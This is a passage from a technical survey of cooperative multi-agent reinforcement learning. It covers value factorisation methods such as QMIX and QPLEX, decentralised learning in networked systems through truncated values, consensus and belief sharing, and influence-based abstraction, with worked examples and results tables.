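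Hu and colleagues removed the restriction and let the mixer combine the utilities in any way. In the game above, the agents mostly took their highest-utility actions during training and explored occasionally. The unrestricted mixer learned all nine rewards correctly, and both agents picked A. A version with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks. That version also used different learning targets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the restriction.

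Hu and colleagues argue that solutions which fit every reward but rank the wrong actions highest for individual agents are unstable saddle points, so training moves away from them. The proof cannot be right as stated, because their loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, which is never negative and is zero at each of these solutions. Each solution is therefore a minimum, and training that reaches one has no error left to correct. The experiments still show that an unrestricted mixer can work, but not why it works or when it will fail.

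### One local history, different best actions

A more flexible mixer does not help when an agent cannot tell which situation it is in. Suppose the large bin is worth only 3 points. If both small bins are full, the robots should stay in their rooms and earn 4. Otherwise they should meet in the hall and earn 3. So when A's bin is full, A should stay if B's bin is also full and go to the hall if B's is empty. But A's utilities are the same in both cases, so no utilities satisfy IGM for the true values. With each bin full half the time, a controller that sees both bins earns 3.25 on average. Robots acting separately can earn at most 3, by always going to the hall.

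Hong, Jin and Tang (2022), in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a lossy decomposition. In their proof, they show that a lossless decomposition would require two states that look the same to the agents to have the same best joint action. They say this is impossible in practical applications, but that claim is too strong. For example, if the large bin is worth 1 point, a robot with a full bin should stay whatever the other robot has.

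They also argue that the loss builds up during training, because errors in later estimates carry over into earlier ones.

To test for the loss in StarCraft, Hong and colleagues trained a group of agents with a sight range of 9 and then trained other agents to imitate them. Some imitators also had a range of 9, while others had a range of 0 and observed only their own attributes and available actions. The imitators with range 0 learned distorted action values and therefore chose wrong actions, so the original policies depended on information that these imitators lacked. The imitators with range 0 could probably still detect some enemies, because a unit can attack only enemies within shooting range, and the list of available actions shows whether there are any.

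The paper's remedy keeps the loss out of the temporal-difference updates. It uses value decomposition to train expert agents that see the whole state, and trains learners with only local observations to imitate them. The learners control the units, and the experts indicate what they would have done in the situations the learners reach, a procedure known as DAgger. Learners that copy only the experts' own games get no guidance on recovering from mistakes the experts never make. The table gives percentage win rates for agents with sight range 0. DMIX is a related method that learns the whole distribution of returns.

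| Battle | QMIX | QMIX with imitation | QPLEX | QPLEX with imitation | DMIX | DMIX with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines v 8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots v the same | 90.2 | 93.3 | 87.0 | 88.3 | 76.2 | 91.7 |
| 5 marines v 6 | 36.4 | 50.6 | 5.0 | 38.9 | 58.7 | 59.0 |
| 8 marines v 9 | 33.9 | 70.8 | 36.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| 3 stalkers v 5 zealots | 1.9 | 43.9 | 18.9 | 31.6 | 3.3 | 40.6 |
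| Mixed force of 10 v 12 | 26.2 | 55.4 | 0.0 | 55.4 | 0.0 | 46.2 |
| Average | 47.8 | 68.9 | 41.0 | 63.1 | 50.4 | 67.0 |

The gains are large in most of the harder battles, but they don't prove that accumulated error was the cause. An expert that sees the whole state also has an easier learning problem, which could improve results by itself. With a sight range of 9, where agents can see nearly everything relevant, imitation helped in the battle of 5 marines against 6 but made results worse for the 3 stalkers.

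As Rashid and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier, imitation also has a weakness because the expert's choices rest on information the learner will never have. In Hong and colleagues' method, a learner's value for an action is the share of matching situations in which the expert would take it. Suppose the large bin is worth 3 points and each small bin is full 60% of the time. When A's bin is full, the expert keeps A in its room 60% of the time, so A learns to stay, and B does the same. The team then averages 2.88 points, less than the 3 it would get if the agents always met in the hall. An expert that sees everything also never has to look for information, so its imitators won't learn to look for it.

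### When the mixer sees the state

QMIX's mixer uses the state in training, although no agent will have it later. A critic that sees only the state can give biased updates, so this might seem risky here too. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the theory behind these methods uses histories while the usual code feeds in the state. Since agents cannot see the state, they restate IGM with an average over the states that are possible given the joint history:

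$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\big] = \Big(\arg\max_{a_i} q_i(h_i, a_i)\Big)_{i}$$

QMIX meets this condition. Its utilities depend only on local histories, and the state can change how much weight each utility gets but not which action has the highest utility. The same joint action is therefore best in every state, and so also on average. This argument also applies to QPLEX. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that the state adds no bias beyond that of the restricted mixer.

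The agents are guaranteed to choose the joint action that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ ranks first, but that action can still be the wrong one. Suppose the large bin has its original reward of 6, and B empties its own bin if it is full and otherwise goes to the hall. Suppose also that A's bin is full, B's bin is full 75% of the time, and A tries both actions equally often. Staying earns an average of 3.5 and going to the hall earns 3, so A should stay.

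A monotonic mixer that takes the contents of B's bin as input can fit the rewards exactly when they agree with A's ranking, but otherwise has to give both actions the same value. If A ranks the hall first, the mixer is off by 1 point in 75% of cases, for a mean squared error of 0.75. If A ranks staying first, it is off by 2 points in 25% of cases, for an error of 1. Minimising the loss therefore trains A to rank the hall first, which is the worse choice, while a plain sum would rank staying first. The same problem arises if the mixer uses the joint history instead of the state, because the joint history also reveals what is in B's bin.

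The theory is weaker for *Weighted QMIX* (2020) and QPLEX. Weighted QMIX gives more weight to good joint actions during training, but its analysis assumes that every agent sees the state, and Marchesini and colleagues could not extend their proof to it. QPLEX can no longer represent every IGM value function if its weights depend on the state instead of the joint history. Baisero and colleagues found in 2025 that QFIX can, once its values are averaged over states, if its weights use both history and state. If the weights use only the state, QFIX still satisfies IGM, but they could not prove that it can represent every IGM value function. Their StarCraft experiments used only the state, to match the existing QPLEX code, so the good results don't depend on QFIX having that ability.

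Marchesini and colleagues also tested whether the mixer needs the state by replacing it with random noise or zeros. They used a lighter version of the StarCraft benchmark, in which a return of 20 means the team defeated all its enemies. The averages below come from ten runs with unchanged settings.

| Battle | Method | State | Noise | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots v 3 and 6 | QMIX | 16.0 | 12.4 | 11.4 |
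| | QPLEX | 17.4 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| 5 stalkers and 10 zealots v the same | QMIX | 15.8 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| | QPLEX | 16.4 | 16.4 | 17.1 |
| 7 stalkers and 7 zealots v the same | QMIX | 16.7 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| | QPLEX | 16.3 | 14.1 | 12.5 |

Without the state, QMIX did clearly worse in all three battles. This agrees with Rashid and colleagues, who found in 2020 that QMIX needed the state to perform consistently across tasks. But much of the difference may come from the training settings. When Marchesini and colleagues tuned the settings for noise and zeros in the second battle, QMIX reached 14.5 and 14.7, close to its 15.8 with the state. QPLEX reached 18.0 and 18.3, while its tuned version with the state reached 16.2, give or take about 2 points.

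## Distance between agents, and sharing estimates instead of states

QMIX's mixer, like a central critic, usually takes the whole team's state as input during training. In a network of hundreds of routers, that is a lot of data, and most of it may hardly matter to any one agent. A queue on the far side of the network can affect a router only through the routers in between.

### How influence fades with distance

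Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, describe such a system as a graph. Each agent $i$ has its own state $s_i$. Its next state depends on its own action and on the current states of its neighbourhood $N_i$, which is the agent itself and everyone directly linked to it:

$$P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = \prod_i P_i(s_i' \mid s_{N_i}, a_i)$$

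Each agent follows a localised policy, choosing its action based only on its own state. It earns a local reward, and the team's reward is the average of the local ones. In one example, the agents are places in an epidemic. A place's risk of infection depends on how many neighbouring places are infected and on its own control measures. It earns 1 point per step for staying healthy, minus the cost of the measures.

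Let $Q_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ be the expected discounted sum of agent $i$'s own rewards. It depends on the whole network, because a distant infection may eventually reach agent $i$. The exponential decay property limits this dependence. It holds with constants $c$ and $\rho < 1$ if changing the states and actions of all agents more than $\kappa$ links away changes $Q_i$ by at most $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$, for every agent $i$, every $\kappa$ and every set of localised policies.

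If local rewards lie between 0 and $r$, the property always holds with $\rho = \gamma$ and $c = r/(1-\gamma)$, because an effect travels at most one link per step.

1. Take two situations that are the same within $\kappa$ links of agent $i$ and differ in any way beyond that.
2. What agent $i$ experiences at step $t$ depends only on the starting situation within $t$ links. Its expected rewards are therefore the same in both situations up to and including step $\kappa$.
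3. From step $\kappa+1$ onwards, the expected rewards can differ by at most $r$ per step. With discounting, the differences add up to at most $r\gamma^{\kappa+1}/(1-\gamma)$.

The argument holds only if policies are localised. A central controller could react immediately to a distant infection, and the infection's effect would then travel without passing through the links in between.

### Truncated values

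A truncated value function uses only the states and actions of agents within $\kappa$ links. Qu and colleagues define it as a weighted average of $Q_i$ over everything further away:

$$\hat{Q}_i(\text{near}) = \sum_{\text{far}} w(\text{far} \mid \text{near})\, Q_i(\text{near}, \text{far})$$

The truncated value is the same kind of average as a local value when its weights are the true conditional probabilities. But any non-negative weights that sum to one keep it within $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$ of the true value, because the values being averaged all lie within that distance of each other.

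To improve its policy, agent $i$ adds up the truncated values of the agents within $\kappa$ links, including its own, and uses the total where a central critic's value would normally go:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \in N_i^{\kappa}} \hat{Q}_j\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s_i)\Big]$$

Here $N_i^{\kappa}$ is the set of agents within $\kappa$ links of agent $i$. Agent $i$'s update can leave out agents outside this set because their truncated values don't depend on $a_i$ and so contribute zero to the average update. Agent $i$ can therefore improve its policy without predicting the team value, which would take a term from every agent in the network. The error in this update is at most $cL_i\rho^{\kappa+1}/(1-\gamma)$, where $L_i$ is the largest norm of $\nabla \log \pi_i$.

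Agents have to learn the truncated values from data. Qu and colleagues use temporal-difference learning that treats the neighbourhood as if it were the whole state. As the bit-swapping example showed, such a learner can miss the correct average, but here the values it converges to are within $c\rho^{\kappa+1}/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones. When $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is ten times $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$.

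*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends truncated values to continuous states, such as room temperatures, where a table of values is impossible. It approximates each $Q_i$ by a weighted sum of features derived from the neighbourhood's transition probabilities.

### How large the neighbourhood has to be

With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the constant $c$ is 10. Keeping the truncation error to 0.1 requires $10 \times 0.9^{\kappa+1} \le 0.1$, so $\kappa$ must be at least 43. Under the temporal-difference learner's looser bound, $\kappa$ must be at least 65.

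This guarantee holds however strongly the agents affect each other. Stronger assumptions allow much smaller neighbourhoods. If, after $t$ steps, the probabilities for an agent's state and action are within $\mu^t$ of their long-run values wherever the system started, then the decay rate improves from $\gamma$ to $\gamma\mu$, with $c = 2r/(1-\gamma\mu)$.

Many networks have no natural discount factor, and designers care about the long-run average reward per step. $Q_i$ then measures how much more than its long-run average agent $i$ will collect from a given start. Late effects count in full, so decay is no longer automatic. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that decay can't hold in general, because such networks can encode graph colouring and other problems with no known efficient solution.

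They prove that the decay property holds when interactions are weak. Let $C_{ij}$ be the most that a change in agent $j$'s state can alter the probability of any event in agent $i$'s next state. For $C_{ii}$, agent $i$'s action may change as well as its state. If these influences add up to at most $\rho < 1$ for every agent, the decay rate is $\rho$ and $c = r/(1-\rho)$. Suppose an agent's next bit copies its left neighbour 20% of the time, its right neighbour 20% of the time and its own action 10% of the time, and is otherwise a coin toss. The influences add up to 0.5, so $c = 2$, and $\kappa = 4$ is enough.

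The table gives the neighbourhood needed for an error of at most 0.1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Setting | $c$ | Decay rate | $\kappa$ needed | Agents within $\kappa$ links on a line | On a square grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 10 | 0.9 | 43 | 87 | 3,785 |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.7$ | 3.33 | 0.7 | 9 | 19 | 181 |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.9$, with $\mu = 0.5$ | 3.64 | 0.45 | 4 | 9 | 41 |
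| Average reward, influences of at most 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 41 |

Even $\kappa = 4$ can make a table of values too large. If each agent has two states and two actions, nine agents have 262,144 combinations, but 41 agents have about $5 \times 10^{24}$. If all agents are neighbours, $\kappa = 1$ already covers the whole team. The guarantees are therefore practical mainly in sparse networks where coupling is weak or the influence of the past fades quickly.

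The condition on influences is sufficient but not necessary. A robot whose battery level changes slowly has $C_{ii}$ close to 1, so it can fail the test even if no other robot ever affects it. (Markov entanglement, by contrast, is zero for agents that never affect each other.)

In practice, small neighbourhoods can do better than the bounds suggest. Qu and colleagues tested a line of eight agents with $\gamma = 0.7$. Only the first agent could receive a reward, and to keep receiving it, that agent needed the second to stay in the right state, which depended on the third, and so on down the line. Performance improved with $\kappa$, but only slightly beyond $\kappa = 1$, whereas the bound in the table requires a $\kappa$ larger than the number of links in the line. The test was easy in one respect, because the best policy is for every agent to take the same action all the time. In a second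 test, 36 wireless users on a grid had to avoid sending packets to the same access point at once. Training with $\kappa = 1$ beat independent learning, which is the case $\kappa = 0$, and $\kappa = 2$ added little.

An agent still needs the states and actions of every agent within $\kappa$ links to evaluate its truncated value. In this method, the agents exchange that information only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on only its own state and no longer has the inputs to predict even its own future rewards as accurately as it could during training.

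### Good values, poor policies

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* whether agents that learn from their neighbourhoods can reach the best policies. They identify two obstacles that more accurate value estimates would not remove.

The first, which they call multiagency, is that each agent adjusts its own policy separately. Two agents each choose $a$ or $b$. The team earns 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing otherwise. If they choose $a$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the average reward is

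$$J = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq.$$

Raising $p$ helps only if $q$ is above one third, and raising $q$ helps only if $p$ is. If both probabilities start below one third, the agents will therefore settle on $b$ and earn 1, much as in the Climb Game. A central controller does not get stuck this way, because its average reward is linear in the probabilities it gives to the four joint actions.

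The second obstacle is partial observability. Agent 1 repeatedly chooses left or right without seeing agent 2's state, which is L, M or R, in that order. Left moves the state one step toward L, and right moves it one step toward R. The state stays where it is if it is already at that end. The team earns a point in L and in R but not in M. If agent 1 chooses each action half the time, all three states are equally common and the team earns 2/3 per step. Choosing left is then better than average by 1/3 in L, worse by 1/3 in R, and neutral in M. These cancel out, so the update is zero even if agent 1's critic knows every value exactly. Yet agent 1 could raise the team's earnings to 10/13 per step on its own by choosing left only a quarter of the time.

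This second example proves that a zero update doesn't guarantee a good policy, but it doesn't prove that learners will get stuck at such a point. The even split is the worst policy agent 1 can have, while always choosing right eventually earns a point every step. The slightest noise would push agent 1's policy away from the even split.

For ordinary training, Zhang and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the gradient of the average reward, $\nabla J$, becomes small. Each agent's critic is a weighted sum of a limited number of features of its neighbourhood. With suitable shrinking step sizes, the best policy found in $T$ steps satisfies

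$$\min_t\, \mathbb{E}\|\nabla J\|^2 = O\big(T^{-(1-a)} + \varepsilon_{\text{FA}}^2 + \rho^{2(\kappa+1)}\big),$$

where $a$ is between ¾ and 1. The first term comes from limited data and falls more slowly than $T^{-1/4}$. The second comes from having too few features and the third from ignoring distant agents, and more training reduces neither of these.

With a fixed number of features, widening the neighbourhood can worsen the second term while improving the third. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with simulated machines whose health depends on their neighbours' health and past maintenance. With 16 features on a line of machines, the average reward per machine was 0.676 for $\kappa = 1$ but only 0.392 for $\kappa = 3$, with wide variation between runs. With 32 features, the two settings did equally well. In the same 3,000 training steps, critics that used a full table never got above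 0.369 on lines and stayed near 0.058 on grids.

To overcome the two obstacles, the method rewards randomness. It adds $\iota$ times the agents' entropies to the objective, averaged over each agent's states with fixed weights. The entropy of an agent's choice, $-\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$, is greatest when all its actions are equally likely. If $\iota$ is large enough, the curvature of this bonus outweighs that of the original objective, and the new objective has only one peak. The agents then approach the best value of the new objective, up to the same approximation errors, as long as every action keeps some minimum probability.

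But the best policies for the new objective can be poor for the team. In the game with $a$ and $b$, any $\iota$ above 0.75 leaves a single peak. At $\iota = 1$, each agent chooses $a$ about 80% of the time, and the team earns 1.33 on average, which is better than 1 but well short of 2. At $\iota = 2$, the team earns 0.88, less than if both agents had settled on $b$. The required bonus also grows with the number of states, because the theorem's threshold is inversely proportional to the smallest state weight, which is at most 1/20 with 20 states. Zhang and colleagues call the bonus a remedy rather than a universal fix.

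### Averaging what the agents have learned

Agents can exchange the parameters of their critics instead of their states. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018) introduced this for agents that have private rewards but aim to maximise the network's average reward. Ren and colleagues note that these agents share a global state. The agents also observe each other's actions, so only their rewards are hidden.

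*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the steps. Each agent $i$ has a critic $Q(s, \mathbf{a}; \theta_i) = \theta_i^{\top}\phi(s, \mathbf{a})$, where $\phi$ is a list of features that is the same for everyone. It also keeps a running average $J_i$ of its own reward. After each step it computes the error

$$\delta_i = r_i - J_i + Q(s', \mathbf{a}'; \theta_i) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}; \theta_i)$$

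and adds $\alpha \delta_i \phi(s, \mathbf{a})$ to its parameters. Then it replaces them with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' parameters, $\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_j C_{ij}\theta_j$, where $C$ now holds the averaging weights. This second step is known as consensus.

It works because the critics are linear. Suppose the weights in each row and each column of $C$ sum to one, so that averaging leaves the network-wide mean $\bar{\theta}$ unchanged. Taking the mean of all the agents' updates then gives

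$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow \bar{\theta} + \alpha\big[\bar{r} - \bar{J} + Q(s', \mathbf{a}'; \bar{\theta}) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}; \bar{\theta})\big]\,\phi(s, \mathbf{a}),$$

which is exactly the update of a central learner that receives the average reward $\bar{r}$. No agent ever has to reveal its reward directly.

Repeated averaging also keeps each agent close to this mean. Suppose three agents in a line hold the parameters 6, 0 and 0. Each end agent gives weight 2/3 to its own parameter and 1/3 to the middle agent's, and the middle agent weights all three equally. They hold 4, 2 and 0 after one round, and 3.33, 2 and 0.67 after two. After the first round, the gaps to the mean of 2 shrink by a third each round.

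An agent can thus learn the team value of any state and joint action, including the part that comes from rewards it never sees, as far as the features allow. It cannot tell from this estimate how much reward each agent earns. If the agents saw different parts of the state, their features would differ, and the mean would no longer follow the central learner's update. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) applies consensus to MADDPG's critics, which are neural networks. The argument above is also not exact for these critics, because a neural network's output is not linear in its parameters.

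### Sharing beliefs about a hidden state

When the state is hidden, agents can exchange beliefs as well as parameters. A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state. In *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing* (Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed, 2023), $K$ agents receive noisy private observations of a common state and estimate the average reward under a fixed policy.

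1. Agent $k$ multiplies its prior belief $\eta_k(s)$ by $L_k(o_k \mid s)^{\beta}$, the probability of its observation in each state, raised to a power $\beta$.
2. It combines the result with its neighbours' results by a weighted geometric mean, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.
3. It chooses an action based on this belief and receives its own reward.
4. It predicts the next state from its belief and its neighbours' actions, averaging over what the other agents might have done.
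5. It updates its value parameters by temporal-difference learning, with beliefs in place of states, and averages them with its neighbours' parameters.

The power $\beta$ corrects for the averaging in step 2. Suppose two agents listen for the tiger in Dec-Tiger, each with 85% accuracy, and both hear it on the left. With $\beta = 1$, the geometric mean of their two identical beliefs is the same belief, so they stay 85% sure. With $\beta = 2$, each agent first counts its own report twice, and the mean is 97%, the correct probability given both reports. In general, if all $K$ agents are directly connected with equal weights and $\beta = K$, each agent's belief equals the one a central observer would compute.

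In other networks a gap remains. Kayaalp and colleagues bound it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the long run, the expected divergence of agent $k$'s belief from the central one is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{K}\,\beta \lambda\, \ell_{\max} + (K - d_{\min})\,\tau}{1 - m}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the larger of $|1 - K/\beta|$ and $\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ measures how slowly averaging spreads information through the network and equals 2/3 for the three agents in a line. The largest absolute log-probability of an observation is $\ell_{\max}$, and the smallest number of neighbours any agent has, counting itself, is $d_{\min}$. The constant $\tau$ limits the error from not knowing distant agents' actions, and $m < 1$ is the largest share of the difference between two beliefs that can remain after one step of the environment.

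The bound is zero for a fully connected network with $\beta = K$, but it grows quickly away from that case. With eight agents, $\beta = 8$, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\ell_{\max} = 2$ and $m = 0.5$, the bound is about 90 even when $\tau = 0$. If there are 100 possible states, an agent with no information that gives them equal probability is never more than $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ from the central belief. Actual beliefs may be much closer to the central belief than the bound guarantees.

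Two further bounds apply to the value parameters, and both require a penalty on large parameters. The first limits the agents' average distance from their common mean to at most about $\alpha\lambda_2\varepsilon/(1-\lambda_2)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a constant. The second limits the distance from that mean to the parameters of a learner with the central belief, and it is proportional to the belief gap. A smaller learning rate can make the agents agree as closely as we like, but it does not reduce the second bound, so they may agree on inaccurate parameters.

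Kayaalp and colleagues simulated eight sensors tracking an evasive target on a 10 by 10 grid. Averaged over three runs, the squared temporal-difference errors were about as small as those of the learner with the central belief. But those errors measure whether successive estimates are consistent, not how close the estimates are to the actual returns.

With belief sharing, an agent can estimate the team value without receiving anyone's raw observations or rewards. It still can't know what distant agents have just done, or the true state if the pooled observations leave it uncertain. It also needs correct models of its own observations and of how the state changes. The agents exchange beliefs during execution as well as training. A neighbour learns almost as much from a nearly certain belief as from the state itself.

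### Learning with few rounds of communication

All the methods above exchange information at nearly every training step. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints* (Xiong and Singh, 2026) studies agents that see the full state but learn the team's rewards and each other's actions only in occasional communication rounds. Between rounds, each agent has to use data collected under older policies to estimate the value of its own actions, averaged over what its teammates do.

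The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each old reward by the probability of the teammates' actions under their current policies divided by the probability under their old ones. These weights can become very large. If three teammates have each gone from choosing an action 10% of the time to 50%, the weight is $5^3 = 125$, and one rare sample can dominate the estimate.

Xiong and Singh's method, base policy prediction, reduces these weights. In a communication round, the agents use their current gradients to predict their policies over the next several updates, and collect data under each predicted policy. If the prediction for each of the three teammates is 45% and the actual figure is 50%, the weight is only about 1.4. The agents also share their current policies in that round, so each can work out, without further messages, how its teammates' policies change afterwards.

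A new round starts when the value estimates have changed too much, or at the latest after a number of updates of order $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy. In a one-step game, training takes about $1/\varepsilon$ updates and a number of rounds of order $\varepsilon^{-3/4}$. For a target ten times as strict, the agents need about 5.6 times as many rounds but 560 times as many samples.

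The target is a set of policies in which no agent can gain more than about $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. Two agents that have settled on $b$ in the game above already meet it, although they earn half of what they could. The proof also assumes that throughout training, each agent's best action is better than its second best by a fixed margin and has at least a minimum probability of being chosen. In tasks with several steps, the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of global states, and there are very many global states if every agent has its own state.

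When agents communicated a tenth as often as usual, those trained using MAPPO with base policy prediction learned more slowly but finished with similar results on two simulated navigation tasks and three StarCraft scenarios. Ordinary MAPPO failed to learn with communication this infrequent. In StarCraft, the reduced communication began only once the agents were winning 30% of their battles, so those results don't show that agents can learn from scratch with so little communication.

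## Predicting the rest of the system from one's own history

An agent that receives no messages from its teammates still has its own history, which often contains evidence of what they have done. A waiter who remembers how long earlier dishes took can estimate when the next one will be ready without knowing how the cook prepares it.

### What an agent needs to know about the outside

*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) examines what agent $i$ must know to compute its best response, the policy with the highest expected return when the other agents' policies are fixed. In principle, the agent has to reason about the whole state and everything the others may have observed, because their actions depend on their histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

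Influence-based abstraction replaces this problem with a smaller one.

1. Choose a local state $x$, the variables that agent $i$ will model. It must include every variable that directly affects the agent's observations or rewards. The agent need not be able to see these variables.
2. Find the influence sources $u$, the outside variables and teammates' actions that directly affect the local state.
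3. Find a part $D$ of the local variables' history that contains all the local information about the sources. Once $D$ is known, nothing else in the agent's history helps to predict them. A graph of which variables affect which is enough to find such a set.
4. Compute the influence, $I_t(u_t \mid D_t) = P(u_t \mid D_t, b_0, \pi_{-i})$, where $b_0$ is the starting distribution and $\pi_{-i}$ are the others' policies.

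The local state then changes with probability

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, D_t, a_i) = \sum_{u_t} P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_i, u_t)\, I_t(u_t \mid D_t).$$

One example is a Mars rover that moves more reliably once a satellite has sent it a route plan. The rover models its position and whether it has a plan. The satellite's action is the influence source, and it depends on a battery that the rover can't observe. Suppose the battery is charged or flat with equal probability, a charged satellite sends a plan with probability 1/2 at each step until it has sent one, and a flat satellite never does. The rover can then predict the chance of receiving a plan by remembering only how long it has waited. It predicts a probability of 1/4 at the first step, 1/6 after one step without a plan, 1/10 after two and 1/18 after three.

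Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best policy in the local model is an exact best response in the full system. The local model gives the right probabilities for the next local state, because $D$ contains everything the agent could use to predict the sources. Observations and rewards depend only on the local state, so their probabilities are right too. Every local policy therefore has the same expected return in the local model as in the full system. The rover still doesn't know whether the battery is flat, but it can plan as well with the influence as with a full model of the satellite.

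The theorem assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed. If a charged satellite starts sending plans with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, the rover's first prediction should fall from 1/4 to 1/8, and its later predictions also change. A fixed policy can be a learning algorithm, since a learning algorithm maps past experience to actions, but the influence then has to cover everything the algorithm may have learned from. A best response may not be part of the best team policy, as the Climb Game shows.

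The local model can be much smaller than the full model. With 20 positions, 10 battery levels and 10 possible satellite observations, the full model for the rover has about 1.3 billion states at step 5, while the local model has 140. But the influence has to be computed first, which in this example means tracking up to 32 million combinations of battery level and satellite history. That number still grows exponentially, though it is no longer multiplied by the number of rover positions.

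The local model can even be larger than the full model. In another example, two robots search a house for an object. If neither has found it, the other robot has probably not been in the object's room, but how much can be inferred from this depends on where the object and the first robot were at every earlier step. With $L$ rooms, the local model has $32L^{10}$ states at step 4 and the full model has $8{,}192L^7$, so the local model is larger in any house with seven or more rooms. If the object stays still and the robots' moves never fail, the local model has only $1{,}536L$ states and the full model has $3{,}072L^3$.

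### The price of an approximate prediction

Exact influences are usually too expensive to compute, so an agent may have to learn an approximation. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, limit how much this can lower its return. Let $\varepsilon$ be the predictor's largest error over all steps and all possible $D$, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities. If the task has $h$ steps and no reward is larger than $R$ in absolute value, an agent that plans with the approximate predictor loses at most

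$$2h^2 R\,\varepsilon.$$

The bound follows in three steps.

1. The local transition probabilities are averages over the influence sources, so their error is also at most $\varepsilon$.
2. The return still to come is never larger than $hR$ in absolute value. An error in one step's probabilities therefore changes a policy's value by at most $hR\varepsilon$, and errors in all $h$ steps change it by at most $h^2R\varepsilon$.
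3. The planner may overrate the policy it picks by that amount and underrate the best policy by the same amount, which doubles the possible loss.

If a task has ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. For a source with two possible values, this means the predicted probability must be within 2.5 percentage points of the truth after every possible history. An out-of-date predictor is also approximate. If a rover still assigns a plan probability 1/4 when the true probability is 1/8, its error is 0.25 at the first step alone.

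A second version of the bound replaces $\varepsilon$ with the largest value of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the true influence. This version is useful because training a neural network with the usual cross-entropy loss minimises the average divergence. However, the bound depends on the largest divergence, and a rare history can have a large divergence while barely affecting the average.

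Congeduti and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict influences in three small tasks. After different amounts of training, they computed the best policy for the resulting local model and tested it in the full system. In a version of the rover task, the policy was close to optimal from the sixth pass through the training data, about when the prediction error stopped falling. In the second task, a traffic light had to predict whether cars would arrive from two neighbouring intersections, and prediction error correlated with lost value at 0.638. In the third, two agents fought fires in three houses, and the return rose as predictions improved.

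These correlations are measured across successive stages of training. Prediction error and lost value both tend to fall as training continues, so some correlation is expected. It doesn't show that prediction error could identify the better of two fully trained predictors. The theory and experiments also assume that the agent fully observes its local state.

### Learning to reconstruct teammates

Centralised training offers another way to learn about the outside, because the training data include what teammates saw and did. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use these data as training targets in a method called LIAM (local information agent modelling). A recurrent encoder turns agent $i$'s own observations and actions into a vector $z_t$, from which a decoder tries to reconstruct the teammates' current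 observations and actions. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_t \Big[ \big\| \hat{o}_{-i}(z_t) - o_{-i,t} \big\|^2 - \log \hat{p}(a_{-i,t} \mid z_t) \Big],$$

where $\hat{o}_{-i}$ and $\hat{p}$ are the decoder's outputs. The policy takes $z_t$ as an extra input. After training the agent keeps the encoder, which needs only local data, and discards the decoder.

One agent learned in each task, while the others used one of ten fixed policies without revealing which. In the cooperative task, two agents each had to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each could see only the other's colour. They could send each other messages, and the learner had to work out how its partner used them.

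By the tenth step, the vector $z_t$ was enough to identify both the partner's action and the learner's own colour with over 90% accuracy. In one episode, the decoder's outputs for the three colours all started near 0.3, as expected when all three are equally likely. The learner sent various messages and observed its partner's movements. At step 7 it misidentified its colour as blue and headed for the blue landmark, but after step 10 it corrected itself and went to the red one. Its history contained the information partly because its partner had reacted to its messages.

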